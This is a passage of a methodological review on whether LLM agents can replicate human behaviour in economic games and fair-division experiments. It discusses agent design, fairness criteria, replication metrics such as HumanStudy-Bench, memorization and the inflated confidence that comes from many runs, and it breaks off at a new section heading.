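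After a researcher adjusts an agent until it matches a human result, the match no longer tests the agent. It shows that some design can produce the result, which is much weaker than showing that people produce it for the same reasons. The match may also fail to carry over to other respondents. When Cummins simulated survey respondents, the configuration that best fitted half of the respondents failed on the other half.

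Cross and colleagues respond by testing the design on cases they did not use to build it. They first returned the agent with the strategy component to the trust game, where it still reproduced both effects, which is useful evidence that the new component had not undone the earlier results. But the agents in the two experiments shared a general set of components more than a fixed design, because their prompts differed. The strategy question in the trust game was a single short line that did not mention selfishness, and the public goods agents answered a second theory-of-mind question that the trust game agents were not asked.

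Cross and colleagues next made predictions for situations that the original experiments had not included. Among agents acting as observers, 48.9% punished when they knew their decision would stay private, compared with 64.8% when it was public. The researchers interpret the 16-point difference as punishment that people do for their reputation, and the rest as mostly intrinsically motivated. In the public goods game, letting agents talk before each round raised total contributions from 35.8 to 38.2.

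Nobody in the study tested these predictions on people, so they are still hypotheses. Their directions were also fairly easy to predict, because earlier human research, which Cross and colleagues cite, had found that people behave more generously when others are watching and that communities can agree on rules by talking. The sizes of the effects would be a harder test, but the predicted contribution level with discussion is already implausible. People in the original experiment contributed 42.9 points without any discussion, more than the agents did with it. At best, the simulation predicts how much discussion increases contributions.

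In the conference version of the paper, Cross and colleagues acknowledge that their hand-written prompts are "degrees of freedom" that may limit how far the results generalize. In a convincing test, researchers would fix and publish the model, the prompts and the predicted effect sizes before recruiting participants. They would also include a prediction from the simplest agent to check whether the extra components improve accuracy.

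### Norms without a payoff formula

Public goods games have another weakness as tests of language models. The prompt gives the exact payoff formula, and a model may have learned from its training text what people usually do in this famous game. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, presented at the AAMAS conference in 2026, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues tried to avoid this by leaving the formula out. Their agents fish from a shared lake and have to work out the consequences of their choices from what happens.

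This reverses the public goods game, since agents take from a common stock instead of adding to it. After each harvest, the remaining stock R grows by

r × R × (1 − R/K),

where r is the growth rate and K is the most the lake can hold. If K is 100, a stock of 50 grows by 5 units at r = 0.2, the study's harsh environment, and by 15 units at r = 0.6, its rich one. Each agent must also consume a fixed amount per round, and starves if it runs out. A run ends when the stock collapses, an agent starves or 50 rounds have passed.

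The agents can pay to punish others, and they have two ways of arriving at a norm. In social learning, an agent sees how some of the others acted and how well they did. In the group decision, every agent proposes a rule in ordinary language, all of them vote, and the program shows everyone the winning rule. To test which mattered, Gupta and colleagues removed one or both. Groups with neither lasted 16.2 rounds on average, and groups with only social learning lasted 17.6. Groups with only the group decision lasted 27.1, and 38.2 if their agents had started with selfish beliefs.

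Watching successful neighbours can evidently do harm, because the agent that catches the most today looks like the one to imitate, even if its methods will empty the lake. A shared rule can prevent this, but how much it helped depended on the model. With only the vote, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds, while groups on the other models tested lasted 32.3. In the rich environment, some groups that began with altruistic beliefs caught so little that an agent starved, so a long survival time is not simply a measure of generosity.

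Gupta and colleagues say they validated the simulation by using agents that follow simple mathematical rules to reproduce findings about human behaviour. For example, they checked that the stock ran out faster after they disabled punishment. These checks support the design of the lake, but they do not compare the LLM agents with human data. The study is therefore better evidence about how models differ than about how human communities form norms.

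### Do models that reason at length contribute less?

Several studies from 2025 suggested that reasoning makes models selfish. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) had GPT-4o play 100 one-shot public goods games in groups of four. It cooperated in 96% of them when it answered immediately, and far less often when it first reasoned step by step. Asking it to reconsider its first answer reduced cooperation by 57.7%. In the study by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview contributed 5.4 and 9.2 tokens out of 20, while models without extended reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7.

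In the same study, more reasoning did not always go with smaller contributions. OpenAI's o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The high setting had only one run, as did o1-preview, because of the cost. The high-setting group also spent so heavily on sanctions that it earned less per round than agents would have earned by contributing nothing and never punishing.

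Differences between models could have many other explanations, such as size and training. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) included two models that can run with or without extended reasoning, as well as two related models from DeepSeek. The rates below cover ten cooperation games, three of them public goods games.

| Model | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
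|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 31.0% | 36.6% |

Switching reasoning on made almost no difference to the first two, and the DeepSeek reasoning model cooperated slightly more. The choice of model mattered far more. Across the 25 models Affonso tested, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Small OpenAI models became less cooperative over successive releases, while Google's Flash models became more cooperative.

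Newer reasoning models may also cooperate more selectively. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) adapted a human study in which participants play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 responded mainly to the partner's strategy and reputation. When the researchers changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always in the player's own interest, these models cooperated almost every time, unlike older models. In the last round of the dilemma, when the partner can no longer retaliate, some still cooperated and others systematically defected.

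For replications, the model's age may therefore be a bigger problem than whether it is a reasoning model. Cross and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Sreedhar and colleagues used a smaller version of it. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested nine models in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and all but GPT-4o defected essentially every time. An agent design that needed a selfish prompt to bring GPT-4o's contributions down to the human level could push a newer model's contributions well below that level.

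## Dividing goods that people value differently: role and form of the question

When players divide money, they all want more of the same thing, so a player who is worse off would prefer a better-off player's share. This may not hold when people value goods differently. If a painting means a lot to one heir and nothing to her brother, he can be worse off than she is without wanting what she got. Experiments with such goods can therefore distinguish between ideas of fairness that coincide in the ultimatum and public goods games.

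These experiments also let researchers vary the participant's role and the form of the question. A participant can be a planner who divides goods among other people, or a recipient who judges her own share. She can construct an allocation, choose one from a list, or rate an existing one. Changing the role or the form of the question can make the same language model appear to follow a different norm.

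### Four criteria and one example

Suppose n people share a set of goods M. Person i values a bundle S at vᵢ(S) and receives the bundle Aᵢ.

- *Envy-freeness*: nobody would rather have someone else's bundle, so vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ) for every pair of people.
- *Proportionality*: everyone gets at least 1/n of the value she places on all the goods together, so vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(M)/n.
- *Equitability*: everyone gets the same value by her own reckoning, or as nearly the same as possible.
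- *Maximin rule*: the person who gets the least value gets as much as possible. The maximum floor in the justice experiment applied this idea to income.

Envy-freeness and proportionality use only each person's own values. Equitability and the maximin rule compare values across people, so they treat 45 units for one person as equal to 45 for another. If all the goods are allocated, an envy-free allocation is also proportional, because a person who values her own bundle at least as much as each of the n bundles must value it at least as much as their average.

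An example comes from a questionnaire by Herreiner and Puppe (2007), in *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly*. Three people value four goods as follows, and nobody can split a good:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 5 | 47 | 45 | 3 |
| Person 2 | 45 | 5 | 48 | 2 |
| Person 3 | 23 | 25 | 32 | 20 |

A planner can give each good to one of the three people or throw it away, which makes 4⁴ = 256 possible allocations. Exactly three of them are proportional, meaning that everyone gets at least a third of her total of 100. Each of the other criteria favours a different one of these three:

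| Person 1, 2, 3 receive | Values | Criterion | Share of people who proposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, BD | 45, 45, 45 | Equitability | 26.2% |
| B, C, AD | 47, 48, 43 | Envy-freeness | 26.2% |
| B, A, CD | 47, 45, 52 | Maximin rule | 12.7% |
| B, AC, D | 47, 93, 20 | Highest total | 9.0% |

In the equal allocation, person 1 would rather have B and D, which are worth 50 to her, and person 2 would rather have C. The second allocation removes all envy but leaves person 3 with 43. The third has the same minimum as the equal allocation, 45, but persons 1 and 3 do better and nobody does worse, so the usual tie-break for the maximin rule favours it. This also means the equal allocation is not Pareto efficient. The last allocation gives each good to the person who values it most, which produces the highest total (160) but leaves person 3 with 20.

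### What people choose

Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel began this line of research in 1984 by showing people several ways of dividing goods and asking which was the most just. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the answers depended on how strongly the recipients valued the goods and on whether those values reflected needs, tastes or beliefs. People could therefore choose different divisions for two problems with identical numbers.

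Herreiner and Puppe left out such reasons and gave only the numbers. In 2001 they asked 267 economics and law students in Bonn to construct the fairest allocation in up to ten problems, without paying them for their choices. In most problems the students acted as impartial arbiters. They were often willing to waste a good for fairness. In a problem with two people and three goods, about 70% threw away a good worth 5 to each person, which left an envy-free and nearly equal division of the other two.

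In another problem, the most popular division of the goods gave the three people values of 45, 40 and 45, and the students also had 5 units of money to hand out. About 55% gave the money to the second person, which made everyone equal. Only 13% gave it to the third, who would otherwise have envied the first. Envy-freeness had more influence when two allocations had identical values and so could not be separated by equality, with 28% choosing the envy-free one and 12.5% the other.

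The same pattern appeared when people had their own money at stake. In *Envy Freeness in Experimental Fair Division Problems* (2007), Herreiner and Puppe had 204 participants bargain in pairs or threes over virtual goods, which they could exchange for cash afterwards. About 70% of the agreed allocations had the smallest possible gap in payoffs. Among pairs, 51% of agreements were envy-free. Among groups of three, 31% were either envy-free or used the money only to reduce envy. In related work from 2010, Herreiner and Puppe explained such agreements as a two-step procedure in which bargainers first find the most equal allocation, then move to one that makes some people better off and nobody worse off, unless the move creates too much inequality.

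### Models as outside planners

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) gave the same ten problems to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They kept most of the questionnaire's wording, including the statement that there were no correct or incorrect answers. They gave each model each problem 100 times at a temperature of 1. Each prompt contained one problem, whereas the students had worked through all the problems in one sitting.

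| Share of proposals that were | Equitable | Maximin | Envy-free | Highest total | Pareto efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 31% | 34% | 44% | 12% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 33% | 41% | 24% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 24% | 51% | 17% | 54% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7% | 14% | 26% | 36% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8% | 14% | 39% | 17% | 40% |

An allocation can satisfy several criteria, so the rows add up to more than 100%. The percentages within a row don't show which criterion matters most to anyone, because some criteria are much easier to meet. For example, one problem has 28 envy-free allocations and only one equal allocation. Comparing people with models within a column is safer. The clearest difference is that people proposed equitable allocations about four times as often as any model did.

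Among the models, Claude favoured envy-freeness, while Llama favoured the highest total. GPT-4o satisfied envy-freeness and the maximin rule about as often as people did, but wasted less. Gemini proposed envy-free allocations fairly often, but 28% of its proposals met none of the criteria, compared with about 15% for people and the other models. In the worked example, Claude (77%) and GPT-4o (29%) most often proposed the envy-free allocation, while Llama (62%) and Gemini (36%) most often left person 3 with 20.

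*Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026) similarly found that several models, when told to be fair, tended to improve collective welfare instead of spreading benefits equally.

These models may have missed the equal allocation because they couldn't find it, not because they give equality little weight. When Hosseini and Khanna told the models to equalize values in the worked example, GPT-4o succeeded 13% of the time and the others 6% or less. When told to maximize the total, Claude and Gemini succeeded 96% of the time. A model can maximize the total by giving each good to the person who values it most, but finding the equal allocation requires comparing whole bundles. The models' explanations show that they often assigned goods one by one and made mistakes in comparing values.

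Even the required answer format affected the proposals. Hosseini and Khanna normally let a model answer freely, then asked it to restate its answer in a format a program could read. When they asked for that format from the start, the most common proposal changed in three of the ten problems for GPT-4o and in seven for Claude. The format listed the goods with a space for each one's recipient, which may have encouraged the models to deal with the goods separately.

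### Choosing from a menu

Hosseini and Khanna then let the models choose from four or five ready-made allocations. They used one new problem and four of the original ones, for which the options were the allocations people had proposed most often. GPT-4o chose the equal allocation more than 60% of the time in every problem, and Claude chose it more than 70% of the time in all but one. In a problem very similar to the worked example, GPT-4o had constructed the equal allocation once in 100 attempts and Claude never had, but both chose it from the menu more than 80% of the time.

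Gemini and Llama almost never chose it. When Hosseini and Khanna offered only unequal allocations for the worked example, Gemini chose the most unequal one 93% of the time and Llama 73%, while GPT-4o chose the least unequal one 89% of the time. This difference between the models was mostly not visible in the allocations they proposed themselves.

In a simple model of how this can happen, a respondent gives every allocation A a fairness score s(A). When constructing an allocation, she reports the highest-scoring one she finds. When choosing from a menu, she reports the highest-scoring one listed. When rating an allocation, she reports only whether s(A) exceeds some threshold. With the same scores throughout, she might propose an envy-free allocation because she overlooked the equal one, choose the equal one from a menu, and call both acceptable. For GPT-4o and Claude, the menu probably removed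 most of the difficulty of searching, so their menu choices are better evidence of what they prefer among the listed options.

Hosseini and Khanna regard GPT-4o's menu choices as closer to human values on equality. In some problems, however, the menu made the models more egalitarian than people. In the problem with six goods, one allocation is worth 45 to each person, and a second is better for everyone, with values of 52, 48 and 51. Half of the students proposed the second allocation and 9% proposed the first, but GPT-4o and Claude chose the first from the menu more than 80% of the time. The students never saw a menu, so it is unclear how much one would have changed their answers.

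### Models as recipients

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, September 2026) puts models in the position of someone who has received a share. The human baseline comes from Hosseini and colleagues, who recruited 150 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each person imagined being one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure, and judged ten divisions. Han and colleagues gave every model the same 150 sequences of questions and kept its earlier answers in the prompt. They collected about 1,500 answers per model. Their main comparison covers seven models, from the small Phi-4 to GPT-5.6 Terra.

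Unlike the planner study, this one classified most divisions by envy-freeness, proportionality and three weaker criteria. Researchers use weaker criteria because the strict ones can be impossible to satisfy, as when two people both want a single diamond. *Envy-freeness up to one good* allows envy that would disappear if the envied person gave up one item. *Proportionality up to one good* requires that each person would reach her 1/n share if she received one more item. A person's *maximin share* is the most she could guarantee herself if she sorted the goods into n bundles and received the worst one. It is different from the maximin rule.

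In one question, the participant values the whole treasure at $241 and receives a jacket and a barrel of rum, together worth $58 to her. A proportional share would be a quarter of the total, or $60.25, so hers falls short, but one more item would make it proportional. She values the other pirates' bundles at $17, $73 and $93.

| Share judged fair | Envy-free | Proportional | Maximin share | Proportional up to one good | Envy-free up to one good |
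|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81% | 66% | 46% | 48% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 82% | 58% | 42% | 42% | 34% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 64% | 19% | 21% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 53% | 10% | 12% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 48% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 47% | 1% | 1% | 4% |

People and models ranked the criteria in roughly the same order, but most models distinguished between them much more sharply. Many people would apparently accept $58 when an exact quarter was $60.25, whereas GPT-5.6 Terra almost never accepted a share that met only a weaker criterion. More capable models did not match people more closely. Phi-4 gave the same answer as the corresponding person 67% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-5.6 Terra. DeepSeek-70B's acceptance rates were closest to the human ones, but DeepSeek-R1, the larger model it was distilled from, was much stricter.

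The overall pattern in the models' answers stayed the same when Han and colleagues replaced the pirates with siblings, competitors or refugees, and the treasure with prizes or disaster relief. People might be less consistent, since Yaari and Bar-Hillel found that needs and tastes led to different judgments, but Han and colleagues had no human answers for the new stories.

### "Is it acceptable?" and "would you swap?"

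Hosseini and colleagues divided their participants into five groups of 30. Three groups rated their share acceptable or unacceptable. The other two chose one of four bundles, either keeping their own or swapping it for another pirate's, and the researchers counted keeping the bundle as judging it fair. Some groups saw everyone's bundles, and some also saw how the other pirates valued them.

| Share judged fair | "Acceptable?" | Keep or swap | Others' values hidden | Others' values shown | Others' bundles hidden | Others' bundles shown |
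|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 31% | 58% | 47% | 80% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | 63% | 26% | 50% | 39% | 36% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 58% | 36% | 55% | 40% | 77% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 46% | 27% | 44% | 33% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 26% | 30% | 25% | 34% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30% | 26% | 30% | 26% | 33% | 19% |

The form of the question changed people's answers more than anything else, from 73% to 31%. This doesn't mean they changed their minds about fairness, because a person can find her share acceptable and still value someone else's more. She may then take a free exchange without feeling unfairly treated. Asking whether people would refuse to swap is therefore a stricter test than asking whether their share is acceptable, and it also measures self-interest.

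GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave similar answers to both questions, but this is not necessarily a sign of firmer principles. They rejected most shares when asked about acceptability too, including most of those they would have wanted to exchange, so offering a swap could change few of their answers.

DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern from people, accepting only 25% of shares but keeping 46% when it could swap. This may be because it often declined swaps that would benefit only itself. Among participants who could see how a swap would affect the other pirate, people made such swaps 72% of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 99% and DeepSeek-R1 35%. DeepSeek-R1 would therefore seem demanding to a researcher who asked only whether shares were acceptable, but restrained to one who offered swaps.

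People also made fewer than half of the swaps that would have helped both sides, while every model made at least 80% of them. In 17% of the cases where it was possible, people made a swap that helped the other pirate but left themselves worse off, which six of the seven models never did. Some of these swaps may have been generous, and others may have been mistakes, since participants had to compare many numbers.

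The written reasoning of three models suggests that the question affects which criterion they apply. The question was therefore part of the treatment, like the emotion ratings in the punishment experiments. When considering only their own bundle, the models mostly checked whether they had received a quarter of the total. When they could swap, they mostly considered their own gain, unless the division was envy-free. Han and colleagues used another language model to classify this reasoning, and a second model's classifications agreed substantially with the first's.

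### From planner to recipient

Models look tolerant of inequality in the planner study but stricter than people in the recipient study. These findings are compatible because the two roles involve different information. A planner sees everyone's values and can look for an equal allocation. A recipient who knows only her own values can check for envy and proportionality, but she cannot tell whether the others are as well off as she is. Two of the five groups saw enough to make that comparison, but the researchers did not classify the divisions by equality. The two studies' main comparisons also have no model in common, so the difference in results cannot be attributed to role alone.

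Hosseini and Khanna tested the role more directly by telling the planner that it was one of the three people. This clearly changed the models' answers, but not always in their own favour. The main test used a pair of nearly identical problems from the questionnaire. As an outsider, GPT-4o most often gave one person 60, but in her place it most often took only 20. Claude's most common allocation for her also fell, from 60 to 40. When Gemini took another person's place in the same problem, its most common allocation to that person rose from 52 to 97.

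The change of role made no significant difference among the students (p = 0.21). The allocation that gave the decision-maker 60 rose from 28% to 34% of proposals, and the equal allocation fell from 33% to 30%. Hosseini and Khanna conclude that people, unlike models, were unaffected by having a stake. But the goods were imaginary, so the students had no real stake. In these problems only, Herreiner and Puppe had also told them to pick something acceptable to the others and to assume that everyone had to agree, which would have given even a selfish student a reason to moderate her proposal. The paid bargaining experiments are better evidence that people still care about equality when their own money is involved, although there too each person could block an agreement.

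To separate the effect of the role from the effects of everything that changed with it, researchers would have to show people and models the same goods and values in both roles, and give neither role a veto.

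## How to tell whether a replication has succeeded

According to *Large Scale Replication Projects in Contemporary Psychological Research* (2017), projects that repeat psychology experiments with new human participants mainly check whether the new result is statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. This test is too easy for agent studies, because agents can show the right effect at the wrong size, with almost no variety in their answers, or only in the one version of the game that the researcher ran.

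### Four standards

An agent study can match a human one in at least four respects:

- *Direction*: the effect has the same sign.
- *Size*: the effect is about as large.
- *Spread*: the answers fall on the available options in similar proportions.
- *Response to changes*: when the experimenter alters the conditions, agents change their answers where people do and keep them where people do.

The public goods agents that gave more when others could see them met the first standard but not the second, because the increase was about four times the human one. Most of the punishing agents reacted to an unfair split, but their reaction hardly depended on how unfair it was, so they failed the last standard.

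People and agents can give the same amount on average even when their individual choices differ greatly. Suppose 100 people play a dictator game with $10, and 40 keep everything while 60 give $5. Their average gift is $3. If 100 agents each give exactly $3, the averages are identical, yet no agent did what any person did. The standard deviation is about $2.45 for the people and zero for the agents. The Wasserstein distance is $2.40, because matching the people's gifts would mean lowering 40 of the agents' gifts by $3 and raising the other 60 by $2. Such a difference can change other results. For example, if these gifts were offers in an ultimatum game and every responder refused anything below $4, 40% of the people's offers would be rejected, compared with all of the agents'.

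*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) tested both the spread of answers and the response to changes. It used a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Asking for 20 guarantees 20 shekels, but asking for 19 earns 39 if the other player asks for 20, so lower requests suggest a player is thinking more steps ahead. The 108 people in the original experiment typically chose 17. Gao and colleagues ran eight models from early 2024 1,000 times each, and most of the advanced ones chose 19 or 20. Every model's distribution of answers differed significantly from the human one.

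They then ran two variants. In the first, a player who asked for 20 could also earn the bonus if the other asked for 11, and people's choices moved towards 19. In the second, asking for less than 20 always cost the same amount, and people's choices barely changed. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus gave the same answers in all versions, which is the only reason they resembled people in the second variant. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet, unlike people, shifted markedly in that variant. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs at least one change that shifts people's choices and one that does not.

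A replication that meets one standard may not meet another. In Cummins's 252 simulated surveys, configurations that ranked respondents more accurately on one questionnaire were slightly worse at recovering the correlation between the two questionnaires. How well a configuration matched the spread of answers on one questionnaire also did not significantly predict how well it matched the spread on the other. Researchers should therefore choose a standard that fits their claim. To argue that anonymity lowers giving, a researcher needs a simulation that reproduces the direction of the effect, but to predict how many offers will be rejected, she needs one that reproduces the spread of responses.

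### HumanStudy-Bench

*HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common measure of the direction and size of effects in very different experiments. The benchmark, from the team that later built HumanStudyProgram, covers 12 well-known studies, including ultimatum, dictator and trust games. Its software has four stages. Filter selects papers with complete materials, clear statistics and a procedure that works as text. Extract records the participants, design, tests and human results. Execute runs the agents through the procedure, and Evaluate applies the original statistical tests to their answers. Language models do much of this work, and people check the selection and the extracted details.

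The Probability Alignment Score (PAS) measures whether agents and people support the same conclusion. For each test, the software calculates a likelihood ratio Λ, which is how many times more probable the data are if the effect exists than if it does not. It then turns the ratio into a probability:

π = Λ / (1 + Λ).

With π_h for people and π_a for agents, the score is the probability that the effect exists in both or in neither:

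S = π_h π_a + (1 − π_h)(1 − π_a).

If the ratio Λ is 19 for people, π_h is 0.95. Agents with a ratio of 4 have π_a = 0.8 and score 0.77, while agents with a ratio of ¼ score 0.23. When the human data are uninformative, π_h is 0.5 and every agent scores 0.5, so agents are not penalised for failing to reproduce noise. In practice, the software separates positive from negative effects, so two opposite effects do not count as agreement. Agents whose data favoured none of the three possibilities (a positive, negative or no effect) would then score one third.

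The Effect Consistency Score (ECS) compares effect sizes across tests:

ECS = ρ × 2σ_a σ_h / (σ_a² + σ_h² + (μ_a − μ_h)²).

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' effects and people's, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each set of effects. If people show effects of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and agents show effects twice as large, the correlation is 1 but the ECS is only 0.44.

Liu and colleagues tested ten models, each with four kinds of persona. The first was blank, and the second told the model that it was a human participant. The third added an age, gender and education typical of the original sample, and the fourth supplied a short life story. In the updated results, the average PAS was 0.397, and the highest was 0.531, for Gemini 3 Flash with demographic details. Adding these details to a blank prompt raised the scores of nine of the ten models, but by only 0.033 on average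 (p = 0.049). Life stories gave no further improvement overall, because they raised some models' scores and lowered others'.

An earlier version of the paper reported that several models scored lower when told to act as a human. After the team changed some of the models and studies, there was no longer an overall drop. Drawing each answer from a randomly chosen model lowered the average PAS to 0.327, so it did not produce a more human population.

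The best ECS was 0.265. Small human samples limit the possible score, so Liu and colleagues simulated pairs of human replications and found that a perfect imitation would score about 0.93. Most of the shortfall comes from the low correlation ρ, which was at most 0.31. Agents produced large effects where people showed small ones, and vice versa, so shrinking all the agents' effects by the same factor would not correct the mismatch.

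When Liu and colleagues plotted the PAS of individual tests, the agents' scores had two peaks, whereas human scores had one. Agents usually either reproduced a result closely or missed it almost entirely, so an average PAS of 0.4 describes few actual tests. Low variety among the agents may be part of the reason. If agents barely differ from one another, even a moderate number of them gives overwhelming evidence for or against an effect, which pushes π_a towards 1 or 0.

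The strategic games had the lowest average PAS (0.343, compared with 0.464 for social psychology). In one of the original studies, a 1994 experiment with ultimatum and dictator games by Robert Forsythe and colleagues, some groups played for real money and others did not, and unpaid dictators gave more. The benchmark includes both conditions but pays no agent in either, so any difference between them can come only from the text the agents read.

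Most of the ten models are small or inexpensive ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano. Liu and colleagues found no significant advantage for the models they class as flagships, but their results do not show how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform.

### Counting replicated effects

Older and larger studies counted how many published effects reappeared. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024), the 156-experiment replication mentioned earlier, used GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Depending on the model, 73% to 81% of main effects replicated, as did 46% to 63% of interactions, where the effect of one condition depends on another. The effects were two to three times as large as in people. The models did worse on sensitive topics such as race, gender and ethics, so they may also do worse on fairness experiments.

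*Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (Yeykelis, Pichai and colleagues, 2024) repeated 45 marketing studies with 19,447 personas on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76%) but only six of 22 interactions (27%), for a total of 90 of 133 effects (68%). Deck and colleagues mistakenly cite the 68% as the rate for interactions, which is about two and a half times the actual rate. The error matters because, of these counts, the one for interactions comes closest to testing how agents respond to a change in conditions.

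A high count can also mislead by itself. When the original experiments had found no effect, the models in the study by Cui and colleagues still produced a significant one in 68% to 83% of cases. Take the midpoints, about 77% where people showed an effect and 75% where they did not. A researcher who thinks a hypothesis has an even chance of being true, and then sees a significant result among agents, should raise that chance only to

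0.77 / (0.77 + 0.75) ≈ 51%.

This calculation is too pessimistic in two ways. Some of the original null results probably came from human samples too small to detect a real effect, and Cui and colleagues suggest that the models' less noisy answers may have revealed a few of these effects. The calculation also leaves out the direction of an effect, which is informative. Still, a replication rate means little without the rate of false positives.

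Published effects are also not always real. Yeykelis and colleagues cite a large project that could reproduce only 39% of psychology findings with new human participants. If an original finding was a fluke, agents that reproduce it match the published result but not how people behave, yet a count of reproduced findings would still include it as a success.

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used a stricter rule in nine operations-management experiments. It counted a replication as successful only if both of an experiment's hypotheses held. Larger models did better, with Qwen-7B passing three of the nine experiments and Qwen-72B passing seven. A model that passed could still fail to reproduce the distribution of human answers.

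All these counts are for models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may do better, but greater general ability does not guarantee it, since the most capable models in the treasure-division study were among the least humanlike.

### When the model has read the experiment

An agent that reproduces a famous result may be recalling it from its training data. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's finding was published in 1987, so a model that favours the floor constraint could be repeating accounts of what students chose. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing models with human participants, only one of which tested models on new scenarios.

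Gao and colleagues found signs of memorization by asking models to recite the rules of games. The models knew the rules of classic games perfectly but could not produce those of the money request game, which tests the same kind of reasoning. Other researchers had found that models reason at least as deeply as people in one of the classic games, but in the money request game the models reasoned less deeply than people. The only method that reproduced the human distribution was training GPT-4o further on the human results, and Gao and colleagues think the model merely copied them.

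Liu and colleagues tested the memorization explanation directly with four models and two studies. The first study found that people judge a harmful side effect to be more intentional than a helpful one. The second was the trust game. They paraphrased the materials and, separately, replaced the names of people and places with generic descriptions.

| Study | Original PAS | Reworded | Without names |
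|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | 0.968 | 0.924 | 0.916 |
| Trust game | 0.352 | 0.321 | 0.345 |

The scores hardly changed, so the agents were not relying on the exact wording. The team also asked two of the models to identify the studies. Recognizing a study was neither necessary nor sufficient for reproducing it. DeepSeek V3.2 recognized the trust game in 95% of runs but scored only 0.293 on it, while GPT-OSS-120B recognized the side-effect study in 5% of runs and scored 0.997.

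This is a good reply to the claim that memory explains everything, but the rewritten versions kept the structure, numbers and answer options, and a model can absorb a result without being able to name its source. Liu and colleagues argue that any leftover memory would raise the agents' scores, so the true gap with people can only be larger. If so, leftover memory doesn't weaken their conclusion that agents do badly, but it could still explain good scores in another researcher's study.

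The best evidence for defenders comes from the one study in the review that tested new scenarios. Cummins reports that Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict 476 treatment effects from 70 survey experiments. The predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85 and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions, but they overestimated the size of the effects.

Hullman and colleagues describe a method by Manning and Horton that avoids the problem and would suit the public goods game well. The researcher lists every combination of group size, starting money and multiplier she wants to study and has people play a random sample of them. She uses part of that sample to choose the best prompt and the rest to measure that prompt's error. Even if the model has memorized some of the games, the measured error applies to the whole list, but not to games outside it.

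### What a thousand runs can show

Running an agent again costs so little that samples can become enormous, and the resulting confidence intervals look very convincing. Imagine that half of all people would reject an offer of $2 out of $10, while a particular model rejects it 60% of the time. After 10,000 runs, the 95% confidence interval is

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 10,000), or 59% to 61%.

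If a researcher instead asks 100 people and 47 reject the offer, the interval is 37% to 57%. This wide interval contains the true human rate, unlike the narrow one. The narrow interval is correct for this model with this prompt, but it doesn't account for the model's ten-point bias. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating runs as independent participants inflates the effective sample size.

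The model's bias can be expressed as the number of people who would give an equally accurate estimate. When half of people reject, the typical error from sampling n of them is √(0.25/n), which equals 0.10 when n is 25. A model with a ten-point bias is therefore about as accurate as a sample of 25 people, however often it runs. With a five-point bias, it would be about as accurate as a sample of 100. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) develops a formal version of this idea. It uses questions with known human answers to decide how many simulated answers a researcher may count, and the number falls as the model's answers differ more from people's.

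The same logic applies to differences between conditions. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) recommends abandoning a simulation when its estimated bias is at least as large as the effect of interest, because no number of runs could then detect the effect reliably. But estimating the bias requires human data.

Using several models helps only if the analysis treats each model as one observation. Suppose five models reject the $2 offer in 35%, 48%, 60%, 72% and 80% of 2,000 runs each. Pooling all 10,000 answers gives an average of 59% with a confidence interval of 58% to 60%. Treating the five models as five observations widens the interval to 37% to 81%. This interval is still rough, since the models are not a random sample, but it reflects how much the result depends on the choice of model. *A validity-guided workflow for robust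 large language model research in psychology* (2025) similarly advises counting distinct prompts, or treating the runs of one model as a cluster, when planning a sample.

### Picking a configuration that works

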